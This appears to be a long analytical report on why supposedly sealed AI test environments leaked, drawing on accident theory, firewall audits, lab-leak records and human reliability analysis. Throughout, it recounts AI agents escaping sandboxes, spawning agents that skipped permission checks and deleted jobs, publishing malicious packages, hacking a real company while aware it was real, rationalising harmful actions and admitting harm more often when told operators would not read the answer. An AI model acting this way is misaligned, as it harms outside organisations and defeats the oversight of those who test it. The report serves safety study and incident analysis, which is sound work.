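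AI testing is complex in this sense. Like the light at Three Mile Island, the prompt saying that Claude had no internet access reflected what people had intended, not the actual state of the system. OpenAI installed its package server partly to keep containers away from public software libraries, and agents escaped through it. In a case that ai.rud.is takes from Anthropic's Risk Report, several arrangements combined. An employee whose AI use was outside the company's monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, this agent started others that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

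Tight coupling fits AI testing less well. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after operators shut it down, but testers can pause a test. Perrow classed research and development firms as complex and loosely coupled. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of an alert, and Anthropic froze its training environments for a month. But events can move much faster once a model is on the internet. Mythos 5's malicious package was online for less than an hour, and 15 systems installed it. Perrow's theory therefore gives testers reason to expect odd combinations of faults for as long as they do this work, but it does not imply that every such combination must end in an escape.

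Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, disputed Perrow's pessimism by studying organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described flight operations on American aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), and the group also studied air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. The carriers had an answer to Perrow's dilemma. Officers ran routine work by rank, but when the deck became busy, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and reported small errors before they could grow.

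In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories by studying the command of American nuclear weapons. It had never had an accidental detonation, so it seemed a good case for the optimists. In the records he found a series of close calls, some of which the organisation had played down or failed to learn from. A clean record can come from good practice or from luck, and an outsider may not be able to tell which. Irregular's record also looked clean for about six months while its tests were leaking. Many years without an accident may not disprove Perrow's claim either, because his theory predicts that accidents are rare.

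If the Berkeley researchers are right, laboratories with similar technology should differ considerably in how often their isolation fails and how quickly they respond. The contrast between AISI's response to its alert and OpenAI's on June 27 supports their view. But AISI acted a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so its staff had a recent reason to take an unusual signal seriously.

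Anthropic has shown similar alertness. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one. At the time, Anthropic's models were also getting onto the internet from a contractor's machines, and no one at the company knew. Alertness alone probably could not have revealed that fault. A sailor who makes an error on a flight deck usually finds out within seconds, but an open connection goes unnoticed until somebody looks for it. Carrier crews also practise the same manoeuvres for years, while testers get a new and stronger model every few months. The habits the Berkeley group admired may transfer to AI testing, but testers will have fewer chances to learn them from experience.

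### The people who run the tests

Vaughan could draw on thousands of pages written before the accident, and the Berkeley researchers spent long periods watching people work. There appears to be no comparable interview or survey study of the staff who run AI evaluations. An outsider can't tell how often they skip a check, how many alarms they see in a week, or whom they expect to catch their errors. Choosing between fatigue, drift and the other explanations would require that information.

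Outside investigators have examined AI companies, but mostly to answer questions other than why people let safeguards lapse. Wijk and colleagues' inquiry at OpenAI focused on how the agents behaved. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR interviewed Anthropic's employees and examined about 11 weeks of internal data to find out how fast the company was developing its models. METR's separate investigation of the Claude incidents looks more promising, because Anthropic has agreed to let employees share confidential information with METR.

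In a letter of August 10, Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had observed anomalous activity in the test environments before July 23, including unexpected outgoing traffic. Anthropic's reply did not address this, according to his follow-up letter, which repeats the question. Anthropic has said publicly that neither company knew the connection was open, but an employee could have seen strange traffic without understanding what it meant. Normalisation or alarm fatigue is the more likely cause if someone saw such traffic and explained it away. If nobody looked, the companies more probably trusted the set-up, or each believed the other was checking.

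## How often do such mistakes happen, and how do they add up?

No AI laboratory has published how often its supposedly sealed tests have an open connection. The rate can't be calculated from the disclosed cases, because most were discovered through what models did to outsiders, and an open connection that no model uses is easy to miss. Researchers in other fields have counted similar mistakes for much longer, and engineers have worked out how small chances of error combine across many tasks and many checkers. This work doesn't provide a rate for AI testing, but it helps explain which arrangements make an open connection more likely.

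### What an auditor finds in firewalls

Companies guard their firewall settings closely, so outsiders can seldom count the errors in them. Avishai Wool, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, had access because he led the development of a commercial program for auditing firewalls. *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2004) examined 37 sets of rules from 2000 and 2001, all for the same make of firewall. It checked for 12 errors, such as admitting any kind of traffic from outside or letting administrators log in over an unencrypted connection. Nine of the 12 each appeared in more than half of the firewalls. One firewall had a single error, and all the others had more.

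*Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (Wool, 2010) repeated the exercise with 84 newer sets of rules from two makes of firewall, checking them for 36 errors. The rules for outgoing traffic, which matter most for containment, looked worse than those for incoming traffic. More than 80% of the firewalls let large numbers of machines send email directly to the outside. More than 60% had a rule that let some part of the network send any kind of traffic to any address.

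Wool points out that neither sample was random. The rules came from organisations that were willing to pay for an audit, perhaps because they already suspected a problem. He also co-founded the company that sells the auditing program, so he had a commercial interest in finding errors.

The bigger difficulty for AI testing is that he counted departures from accepted good practice, because he couldn't know what each organisation wanted its firewall to do. Some of these were probably deliberate rather than misconfigurations, since office workers need the internet. He also recorded whether a firewall contained an error, not how many chances its administrators had had to make one. His 60% is therefore not the chance that an engineer leaves a test network open.

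Wool's finding about complexity transfers better. He scored each firewall of the first make by multiplying its number of rules by its number of network connections, then adding the number of machines and groups of machines its rules could refer to. For the other make, he used the length of the settings file. The number of errors was roughly 8 × log₁₀(score) − 10, so a firewall scoring 1,000 would have about 14 of the 36 errors, and one scoring 10,000 about 22. Complexity may not be the whole cause, because complicated firewalls also tend to be older and to have had more administrators. But a test network that begins with default deny and gains an exception for each new task also becomes more complex. Wool recommends giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one.

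Wool also found that safer default settings had a limited effect. The manufacturer in his first study had changed its defaults, which should have removed five of the 12 errors, but the average number of errors fell only from 9.6 to 7.2. He thought this was probably because customers who upgraded kept their old rules, so only new installations benefited. In the second study, newer versions had no fewer errors than older ones. Similarly, a laboratory that makes isolation the default for new tests would still have to review its old ones.

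### A closed port and a consultant's line

Even a well-configured firewall protects a network only if all traffic passes through it. On January 25, 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from server to server, reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Staff had believed a firewall protected the network, according to OODA Loop (2003).

The firewall blocked the kind of traffic Slammer used. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC (2003), traced the infection to a consultant who supplied software to the plant's owner. He had connected his company's network to the owner's by a dedicated line that bypassed the firewall. The worm infected the consultant's server, then spread over the line to the corporate network and from there to the plant. Its traffic knocked out a display of safety information for 4 hours and 50 minutes and the plant's process computer for just over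 six hours.

The damage was small. The reactor had been shut down for almost a year, operators had an analogue backup for the display, and an NRC spokesman told CBS News that neither system formally counted as safety equipment.

In February 2002, eleven months earlier, the NRC had warned plant owners about connections that bypass network protections. The owner's information technology staff dealt with the warning but did not tell the plant's small group of computer engineers what they had done. The engineers also didn't know that Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months before the worm appeared.

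Davis-Besse also shows a limit of Wool's method. An auditor who read only the firewall's rules would have found the right port closed and given the owner credit for it. Finding the consultant's line would have taken a list of every connection to the network, which the owner began to require afterwards. One case can't show how often such mistakes happen, and this one became public partly because it involved a nuclear plant.

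### Escapes from biological laboratories

Biological laboratories are a closer match for AI tests than office networks, because their staff deliberately keep something dangerous behind a barrier. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues refuted this in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) by mapping the victims, most of whom had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. According to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who heard the story second-hand, a technician removed a clogged exhaust filter and left a note, but nobody copied the note into the logbook, and the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Reason would call the missing logbook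 entry a lapse.

In June 2014, staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) treated anthrax bacteria to kill them. They checked for growth after 24 hours and saw none, but this was too early for the surviving bacteria to show. They then sent the material to less secure laboratories, where colleagues handled it without the precautions that live anthrax requires. About a week later, somebody noticed bacteria growing on the old plates. Dozens of employees might have been exposed, but none fell ill. The CDC's own investigators mainly blamed the lack of a written plan reviewed by senior staff.

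Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, list Sverdlovsk among 70 reported laboratory leaks that caused outbreaks among the public. Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, searched journals and online reports and found 309 laboratory-acquired infections, eight of them fatal, and 16 pathogen escapes. They attributed 69.3% of the infections to procedural errors.

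That percentage is less informative than it looks. Blacksell and colleagues use "procedural error" for anything from poor training to choosing the wrong gloves, and they include suspected breaches as well as established ones. They also count infected people, not incidents, so one large outbreak can dominate the result. One type of salmonella, Typhimurium, accounts for 154 of the 309 infections, and they attribute 150 of those to procedural errors. Among the other 155 infections, the share attributed to procedural errors falls to about 41%.

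The total is even less certain, because it depends on what people choose to report and publish. Blacksell and colleagues found three infections in Canada over 22 years. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021*, by El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues (2022) at the country's public health agency, describes nine incidents with infections in six years. *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific* contrasts a survey in Belgium that found 94 infections between 2007 and 2012 with a literature search that found 34 in the United States between 2000 and 2009. The survey probably reached cases that nobody had written up, since American laboratories can hardly have been that much safer than those of a far smaller country. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections*, by Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, extended the period to 2024 and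 analysed 712 infections, more than twice as many as in the earlier review. Three extra years are unlikely to account for all of the increase.

American rules on the most dangerous pathogens allow a rough estimate of how often releases happen, because laboratories must report them and the government knows how many people are approved to handle the pathogens. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, the CDC received 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010, and 10,639 workers had approved access in 2010. If the workforce was about that size throughout, there was one report a year for every 117 workers. Only 11 of the 639 reports, fewer than 2%, involved an infection, so a count of infections alone would have missed nearly all the releases.

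The public record of AI containment failures resembles that of biology lab accidents before reporting became compulsory. It consists mostly of harmful cases that companies chose to disclose or reporters uncovered.

### Putting a number on human error

Nuclear engineers also lacked good data on mistakes and developed human reliability analysis, a set of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at a task. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) sets out the best known of these methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP).

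The analyst first watches the work and talks to the people who do it, because written procedures seldom match what happens. The analyst then breaks the job into separate actions and gives each one an error probability, the expected number of errors divided by the number of chances to make them. Next, the analyst draws a tree in which each action branches into success and failure, and multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that sequence. Some branches represent somebody noticing an error and correcting it.

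Working conditions change these probabilities. Swain and Guttmann discuss long hours, stress, poorly written instructions, bad labels and equipment that does not display its true state. SPAR-H, a simpler method from 2005, starts with a standard error rate, which is 0.1% for an ordinary action, and multiplies it for each unfavourable condition. An analyst who judged that a deadline made errors ten times as likely would therefore use 1%. Sandboxes display their true state poorly, since a test runs just as smoothly with the connection open.

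The method also allows for how long an error lasts. In one of the handbook's examples, a technician takes a backup generator offline every Monday to test it and has a 1% chance of forgetting to put it back. An inspector checks straight afterwards and misses the error one time in ten, so the generator has a 0.1% chance of being unavailable for the whole week. If somebody checks again four days later and misses only 5% of errors, the average outage falls from 168 hours to about 104, and the chance that the generator is unavailable when needed falls to about 0.06%. At Irregular, no later check of this kind ended the problem early, and models kept getting out for about six months.

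Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that they had few objective data and based their figures partly on their own judgement and on interviews with plant staff. An earlier reactor safety study, whose approach they largely followed, generally put the upper limit for an error rate at three or ten times the central estimate. Applying these rates to AI testing would add further uncertainty, because reopening a valve is not much like configuring a cloud network.

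### When two checkers are not independent

The handbook's most useful idea for AI testing is dependence, meaning that one failure makes the next more likely. Suppose an operator has a 1% chance of forgetting to open each of two neighbouring valves after maintenance, and either valve alone would do the job. If the two errors were independent, the chance of forgetting both would be 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. But an operator who forgets one valve will probably forget the other too. If forgetting the first always meant forgetting the second, the chance of forgetting both would be 1%, a hundred times higher.

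THERP has five levels of dependence. Let *N* be the share of errors that a second checker would miss when working alone. After the first checker has missed an error, the chance that the second misses it too is:

- *N* with zero dependence
- (1 + 19*N*) / 20 with low dependence
- (1 + 6*N*) / 7 with moderate dependence
- (1 + *N*) / 2 with high dependence
- 1 with complete dependence.

High dependence is thus halfway between an independent check and no second check at all.

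In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park (2026) object that nobody ever documented a basis for these weights, though analysts have used them for over forty years. They tried to measure dependence with student operators on a simplified reactor simulator. Across eight pairs of actions, their estimates ranged from about 20% to 100% of the way from independence to certain failure. Each estimate rests on only one or two cases where someone failed at both actions. The pairs were also successive steps by the same person, which differs from one person checking another. The results support the view that dependence can be large, but don't establish which level a laboratory should assume. In a newer model, which the NRC published in 2021, the analyst works out how a first failure changes the conditions for the actions that follow.

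Some causes of dependence are easy to recognise. The US Department of Energy explained in a 1993 standard why a person who watches a colleague work is a poor check on the result. Having seen the colleague read the procedure, find the label and operate the equipment, the observer will naturally assume that everything is correct, even if the colleague misread the label. Someone who comes later and reads the label afresh is likely to catch the error. In AI testing, a reviewer who reads an engineer's note that the network is sealed is much like the observer, while one who tries to reach an outside address is closer to the person who comes later.

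### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a laboratory sets up 1,000 test environments a year, configures each one separately, and has a 0.3% chance of leaving each one open. These numbers are invented. The chance that every environment is sealed is 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one is open is about 95%. An error rate of 0.3% is careful work by most standards, but the laboratory should still expect an average of three open environments a year.

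If a checker inspects every environment and misses 10% of the open ones, the chance of an open connection in any one environment falls to 0.03%, and the chance of at least one in the year falls to 26%. The benefit of adding a second checker with the same miss rate depends on how independent the two are.

| Dependence between the two checkers | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Chance of at least one open environment |
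|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 3% |
| Low | 14.5% | 4% |
| Moderate | 23% | 7% |
| High | 55% | 15% |
| Complete | 100% | 26% |

With high dependence between the two checkers, the risk is five times as high as it would be if they were independent. The laboratory could not see the difference in its paperwork, because both checkers would have signed every form either way.

The results also depend on the invented error rate of 0.3%. With no checks, the chance of at least one open environment would be 63% if the true rate were a third of that, and more than 99.9% if it were three times as high. Both figures are high enough that a laboratory with no checks should add one, even without a precise error rate. With one check, the same range of error rates gives a chance of about 10% to 59%, so the laboratory would need a better estimate of the rate to know whether one check is enough.

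### One template for everything

Engineers usually build one environment and copy it rather than building 1,000 separately. Suppose the template has the same 0.3% chance of containing an open connection and nobody changes the copies. The chance that at least one environment is open drops from 95% to 0.3%, but if one is open, all 1,000 are. Over many such years, the average is three open environments per year with either method, but separate set-ups leave a few open in most years, while the template leaves none open in almost every year and all 1,000 open in the rare year when it contains the mistake.

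This is a common-cause failure, like the one Swain and Guttmann describe in which a technician misadjusts the test equipment used to calibrate a plant's sensors. Every sensor then has the same error, so comparing them won't reveal it.

Copying also changes the pattern of harm. If each environment hosts one run, and in 1% of runs the model looks for a way out and uses any open connection, separate set-ups give about a 3% chance of at least one escape in the year. With the template the chance is only 0.3%, but a faulty template would lead to about ten escapes. The laboratory has a reason to avoid relying on a single template if it considers ten escapes much more than ten times as bad as one, perhaps because they would hit ten organisations before anyone noticed.

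A template is still easier to defend, because one person can spend a week testing it, while nobody can spend a week on each of 1,000 environments. Fixing the template also protects every new copy, although existing copies may keep the fault, as Wool's upgraded firewalls apparently did. But a template with a long record of trouble-free use seems secure, even though the models that used it may never have looked for a way out. A contractor can also spread one template's fault across several laboratories, as may have happened at Irregular.

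Checks can also have a common cause of failure. If both checkers run the same script, and the script tests only the container's own connection, neither will find a route through the target machines. A 10% miss rate would then mean that both checks always miss the same kind of fault, which makes up a tenth of the total. The second check would catch nothing the first had missed, so the two would be completely dependent even if the checkers worked separately.

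### Why six in 141,006 is not the error rate

In its first account, Anthropic reported six harmful runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. That figure is the product of four chances: that the connection was open, that the model went through it, that it did some harm outside, and that the reviewers recognised this in the transcript. Only the first concerns the configuration, so the figure is not the rate of configuration mistakes.

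The same six harmful runs are compatible with very different rates of open connections. If 1% of the runs were open, models did harm in about 1 in 235 of those 1,410 runs. If only 60 were open, they did harm in one in ten. AISI's test in July gives some idea of the second and third chances. The testers deliberately connected all 122 runs, and agents took unapproved actions in ten of them, or 8%. At that rate, six harmful runs would imply about 73 open ones. But the tasks and mix of models differed, and Irregular wrote that models stayed inside the test environment in the vast majority of runs of the exercise it described, so the true number of open runs could easily be in the thousands.

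The rate of human error should also be measured per environment, not per run, because an engineer configures an environment once and many runs may then use it. Four of the six harmful runs were attempts at the same test, so one wrong setting could account for all four. To estimate the rate, an outsider would need to know how many environments people set up separately, which could be a few dozen for 141,006 runs.

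### What a laboratory would have to publish

The basic figures a laboratory would report are how many environments it meant to seal, how many of those it tested for outside connections, and how many turned out to be open. The last figure would have to include environments that staff found open before any model ran. Those near misses correspond to the 98% of laboratory releases that infected nobody, and without them the figures would cover only the worst cases.

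Readers would also need to know which environments shared a template or script, because 1,000 copies of one design provide about as much evidence as a single environment. To work out how long faults last, they would need the dates each connection opened and closed and the number of runs in between. They would also need to know how often the check misses an open connection, which a laboratory could measure by opening some on purpose and recording how many its staff found. Finally, the laboratory would report how many runs took place on open environments, in how many of them the model used the connection, and in how many it did harm. Rates calculated from these numbers would separate the models' behaviour from people's mistakes.

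If an AI laboratory tested 1,000 independently configured environments with a flawless check and found none open, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since at that rate there is a 5% chance of finding none. AI developers could collect this evidence more easily than biologists, who cannot replay last year's bench work. A program can read thousands of network settings in minutes, and Anthropic was able to search 481 million old transcripts.

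Laboratories have reasons not to publish figures on their mistakes. Detailed figures might help an attacker find weak points, though publishing only totals, without technical details, would largely solve this problem. A company that looked hardest for its mistakes would also appear to have made the most. The same reporting bias distorts the biological record, and it would shrink only if several laboratories used the same definitions and published together.

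### Germs and worms do not look for the door

A capable model may try another route when one is blocked, as OpenAI's agents did when the firewall stopped them and they turned to the package server. The anthrax spores at Sverdlovsk only drifted with the wind. The Slammer worm sent copies of itself to random addresses and could exploit only one flaw, so closing one port on every route would have kept it out of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

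Records of biological and network containment can make an environment seem safer than it is for an AI model, even if the people who set it up make errors at the same rate, because a model may be able to try more routes out. Suppose an environment has 20 possible routes to the outside, each with a 0.3% chance of being open (an invented figure). A worm that can use only one of those routes has a 0.3% chance of getting out, while a model that tries them all has a chance of about 6%.

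The risk of an escape can also rise when people make mistakes at the same rate as before. In the example of 1,000 separate environments, the chance of at least one escape was 3% when models looked for a way out in 1% of runs. If a new model did so in 20% of runs, roughly the rate at which Mythos 5 took unapproved actions in AISI's test, the chance would rise to 45%. A laboratory that judged its checks by last year's lack of incidents would have no warning of this increase.

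The comparison exaggerates the danger in other respects. Testers can stop a run and revoke a model's access, but pathogens reproduce and can't be switched off. A hacking test may need a connection to only one service, so its firewall rules can be far simpler than the office rules Wool studied, which have to let thousands of people work. The models in the Claude incidents mostly began looking elsewhere after something had gone wrong with the task. Testers can therefore reduce escapes by repairing broken tasks, even without improving the firewall rules, and anthrax laboratories have no equivalent measure.

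## Is "human error" the right explanation?

People's mistakes explain only part of what happened, because an open connection does no harm until a model uses it. Anthropic first described its incidents as mainly operational failures, then concluded that its models were also at fault. Some safety researchers would call both accounts incomplete. They treat "human error" as a sign of poor design or bad incentives, and look for those causes. These views can all be correct, but they lead to different fixes.

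### The case for an operational failure

In its July account, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is a model behaving in ways its developers did not want. The prompt had told Claude to attack and that it was offline in a simulation. Practice networks often include realistic details, so such details did not prove that a target was real. On this account, Claude followed its instructions while holding a false belief that people had given it.

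The press repeated this explanation. In *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, Horne (2026) wrote that humans have to make sure the environment is sealed, and that humans make mistakes.

But some facts in the July account did not fit this explanation well. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic reported both facts and said Mythos 5's behaviour was not ideal, but still gave more weight to the operational failure.

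Even after its September reassessment, Anthropic held to the view that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents.

### What the September experiments found

The September reassessment described two faults in the models. They showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic studied three incidents in depth and has given only a preliminary view of the January one.

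Besides reading the models' written reasoning, the researchers ran resampling experiments, in which they altered a clue at a chosen point in a transcript and let the model continue from there many times. With Mythos 5, they added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, much as before. This is the best evidence of recklessness, because the model's conduct barely changed when its stated view did. Only a blunt statement that the machine was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

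The researchers also paused transcripts and asked the model questions. Shortly after choosing its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers, but it hardly ever did so by the time it published the package. When it admitted some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%. It acknowledged harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when told its answer was a private note that the operators would not read.

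Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model in the incident clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions. Anthropic treats this gap as a sign of bias, but some of it is to be expected if the model trusted its prompt, which said that everything was simulated. A good simulation is supposed to look real.

Interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal state, gave even weaker evidence. One of them turns internal activity into written descriptions. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, but for 44 of those actions (19%), the tool's description suggested the surroundings were real. These descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive on its own.

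Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. When the researchers added a registration record showing that the business was several years old, the model still engaged with the site in about 67% of replays, compared with 69% without the record. A banner forbidding access cut this to 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and a note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. The model almost never questioned its authorisation unprompted, but when the researchers asked who had authorised the attack and whether that covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had no permission.

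The internal research model tested whether the internet was real and got the answer wrong. It reached the same wrong answer in 75% of replays. When the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying the situation was real, it backed off every time.

### Newer models in an imitation of the test

Four incidents can't show how common this behavior is, so Anthropic recreated the situation with a simulated internet and a task the model could solve only by going outside its scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived someone or broke into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%.

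Anthropic warns against taking these rates at face value. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. Nobody knows how often models face an impossible task and unclear permission in real work. The models also caused severe harm only when they believed, correctly, that their surroundings or the people in them were fake.

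The differences between models are more informative than the rates, but they also depend on how the test works. In a separate test of whether models would try to escape a simulated sandbox, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try, at about 59% of runs, but its own figures show 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

A later test, Siren, used routine maintenance tasks in sandboxes that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, Mythos 5 misused what it found outside the sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and four newer models in 0.6% to 1.6%. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) cautions that these rates don't estimate behaviour in everyday use. The newer models also raised the possibility of a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, more often than the two older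 ones, and the researchers can't tell whether suspicion or training made them more careful. A model that suspects a test may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

### Why the first explanation changed

In July, Anthropic said that Claude believed the systems it attacked were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed, and blamed its wish to disclose quickly. In a week, Anthropic had had time to read what the models had written but not to test it.

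*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* describes a wider form of this problem. The laboratory sees the technical evidence first, but it also has commercial, political and reputational reasons to settle quickly on a coherent story. Anthropic's explanation was more favourable to its product, but the company could have got this wrong in good faith, because the models' own words supported the explanation and were the easiest evidence to collect.

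A company's first account of an incident is less likely to be wrong about what a model did than about why. Anthropic had to correct some of its facts too, but it could do that by rereading records, whereas testing its claim about what the model believed took new experiments. OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face also differed from what outside investigators later found. Companies could publish what the model did within days and leave the motive open.

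Researchers have often had to correct the opposite mistake, which is to see misalignment in behaviour that has a benign cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a bad action does not prove misalignment, and that further investigation of alarming behaviour has mostly found benign explanations. In the Claude incidents, the benign explanation came first and looked less convincing after further study.

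The September account may change too. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to grade the results, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The company also cites the findings to support its call to pace AI development, so it benefits somewhat from this version as well, although admitting a fault in its own models presumably does it some harm.

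Early explanations can persist. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* covered the reassessment but still said that "The cause was not a model deciding to break out". That is true of how the models reached the internet, but it leaves out what they did next.

### METR's investigation

METR appears to have published no findings on the four Claude incidents by late November 2026. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on September 9, so the initial eight weeks ended in early November if work began immediately. The two sides can extend the agreement, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary.

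Two other METR publications are easy to confuse with this inquiry. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's August report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the speed of AI development, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that the assessment is separate from the hacking investigation.

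The assessment of development speed shows how much an outside inquiry may have to leave out. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR could still tell readers about the removal and state its main conclusions. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it can also remove evidence from the incident report, which may also depend on confidential details of how Anthropic trains its models.

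The terms of the Claude inquiry are otherwise much better than those of the OpenAI inquiry. METR may question employees and see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. In the OpenAI inquiry, Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and a fixed range of dates. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, complained that the seven permitted questions left out how and why the agents' conduct arose.

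Even so, METR may not explain the human side. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such inquiries to establish what "motives" drove an agent and how training and deployment produced them. An inquiry built around those questions could reveal a lot about Mythos 5 without doing much to explain why nobody tested the connection. The announcement also mentions access to Anthropic's employees but not to Irregular's staff, who set up the machines.

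### Error as a symptom

During the Second World War, pilots of American B-17 bombers sometimes raised the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the wing flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls were side by side and felt alike. He put a small rubber wheel on one and a wedge on the other, and the problem largely went away. "Pilot error" was an accurate description of the accidents, but it gave nobody a reason to examine the controls.

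In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006), Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and pilot, uses cases like this to argue that an investigation that stops at human error has stopped too early, because the error is a symptom of trouble deeper in the system. People usually do what makes sense to them given their goals, what they know and what they are paying attention to, so an investigator should find out why an action seemed sensible at the time. Reason's concept of latent conditions rests on a similar idea.

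Applying this approach to Irregular would mean treating "error", the word its chief executive used, as the start of an inquiry. An engineer there had a short deadline and a mix of online and offline jobs, and an unsealed machine showed no sign of a problem. A different engineer might well have left the same connection open.

Human decisions also shaped how the models behaved. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate boundaries, such as accepting that a job can't be done. The other version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff had weak evidence that the boundary tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Alignment tests showed only a small decline, so the company released that version. It now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment,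 a copy trained on more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

This makes it hard to divide the blame between people and models. Mythos 5 was reckless partly because people made a reasonable choice with poor information and wanted a product that was pleasant to use. Dekker would expect that kind of trade-off.

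His approach has a weakness, though. Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator can keep going back until the explanation is "commercial pressure", which is true of almost every company and too general to show what needs fixing. Reason later shared this worry, and in a 1999 paper he asked whether investigators were casting the net too widely, since remote factors are also present in organisations that have no accidents. Other contractors presumably work to tight deadlines without leaving their tests open for six months. A deadline is worth naming as a cause only if someone can show which check it led people to skip, and Irregular has not published enough to show that.

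### Taking away one cause at a time

One way to test these explanations is to imagine the incidents with a single cause removed.

If Irregular had closed the connection, the statement in the prompt would have been true, and the models would almost certainly have harmed nobody, since none of them had to get past any defences to reach the internet. Some doubt remains because Mythos 5 often tried to leave simulated sandboxes and OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted network.

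Correcting the prompt while leaving the connection open would have had mixed results. Mythos 5 gave up its original route when told plainly that it was on the real internet. Opus 4.7 already had this information and needed to be told what was out of bounds. Anthropic's view in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet altogether now looks too hopeful. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came last, immediately before the model's response, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The actual run lasted almost 1,900 actions. A rule in the opening prompt may work better than a reminder halfway through. In the Siren test, written rules cut departures from the sandbox by 68% to 96% depending on the model, but Clubic reports that Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

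Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its 30th action and published the package at around its 1,400th, so a person who checked the alerts every few hours might have stopped it. But Opus 4.7 found the real company at about action 1,816 and was downloading every user's email address by action 1,841, which at the pace of these runs was probably less than half an hour later. Only an automatic stop, or someone already watching, could have reliably prevented that download.

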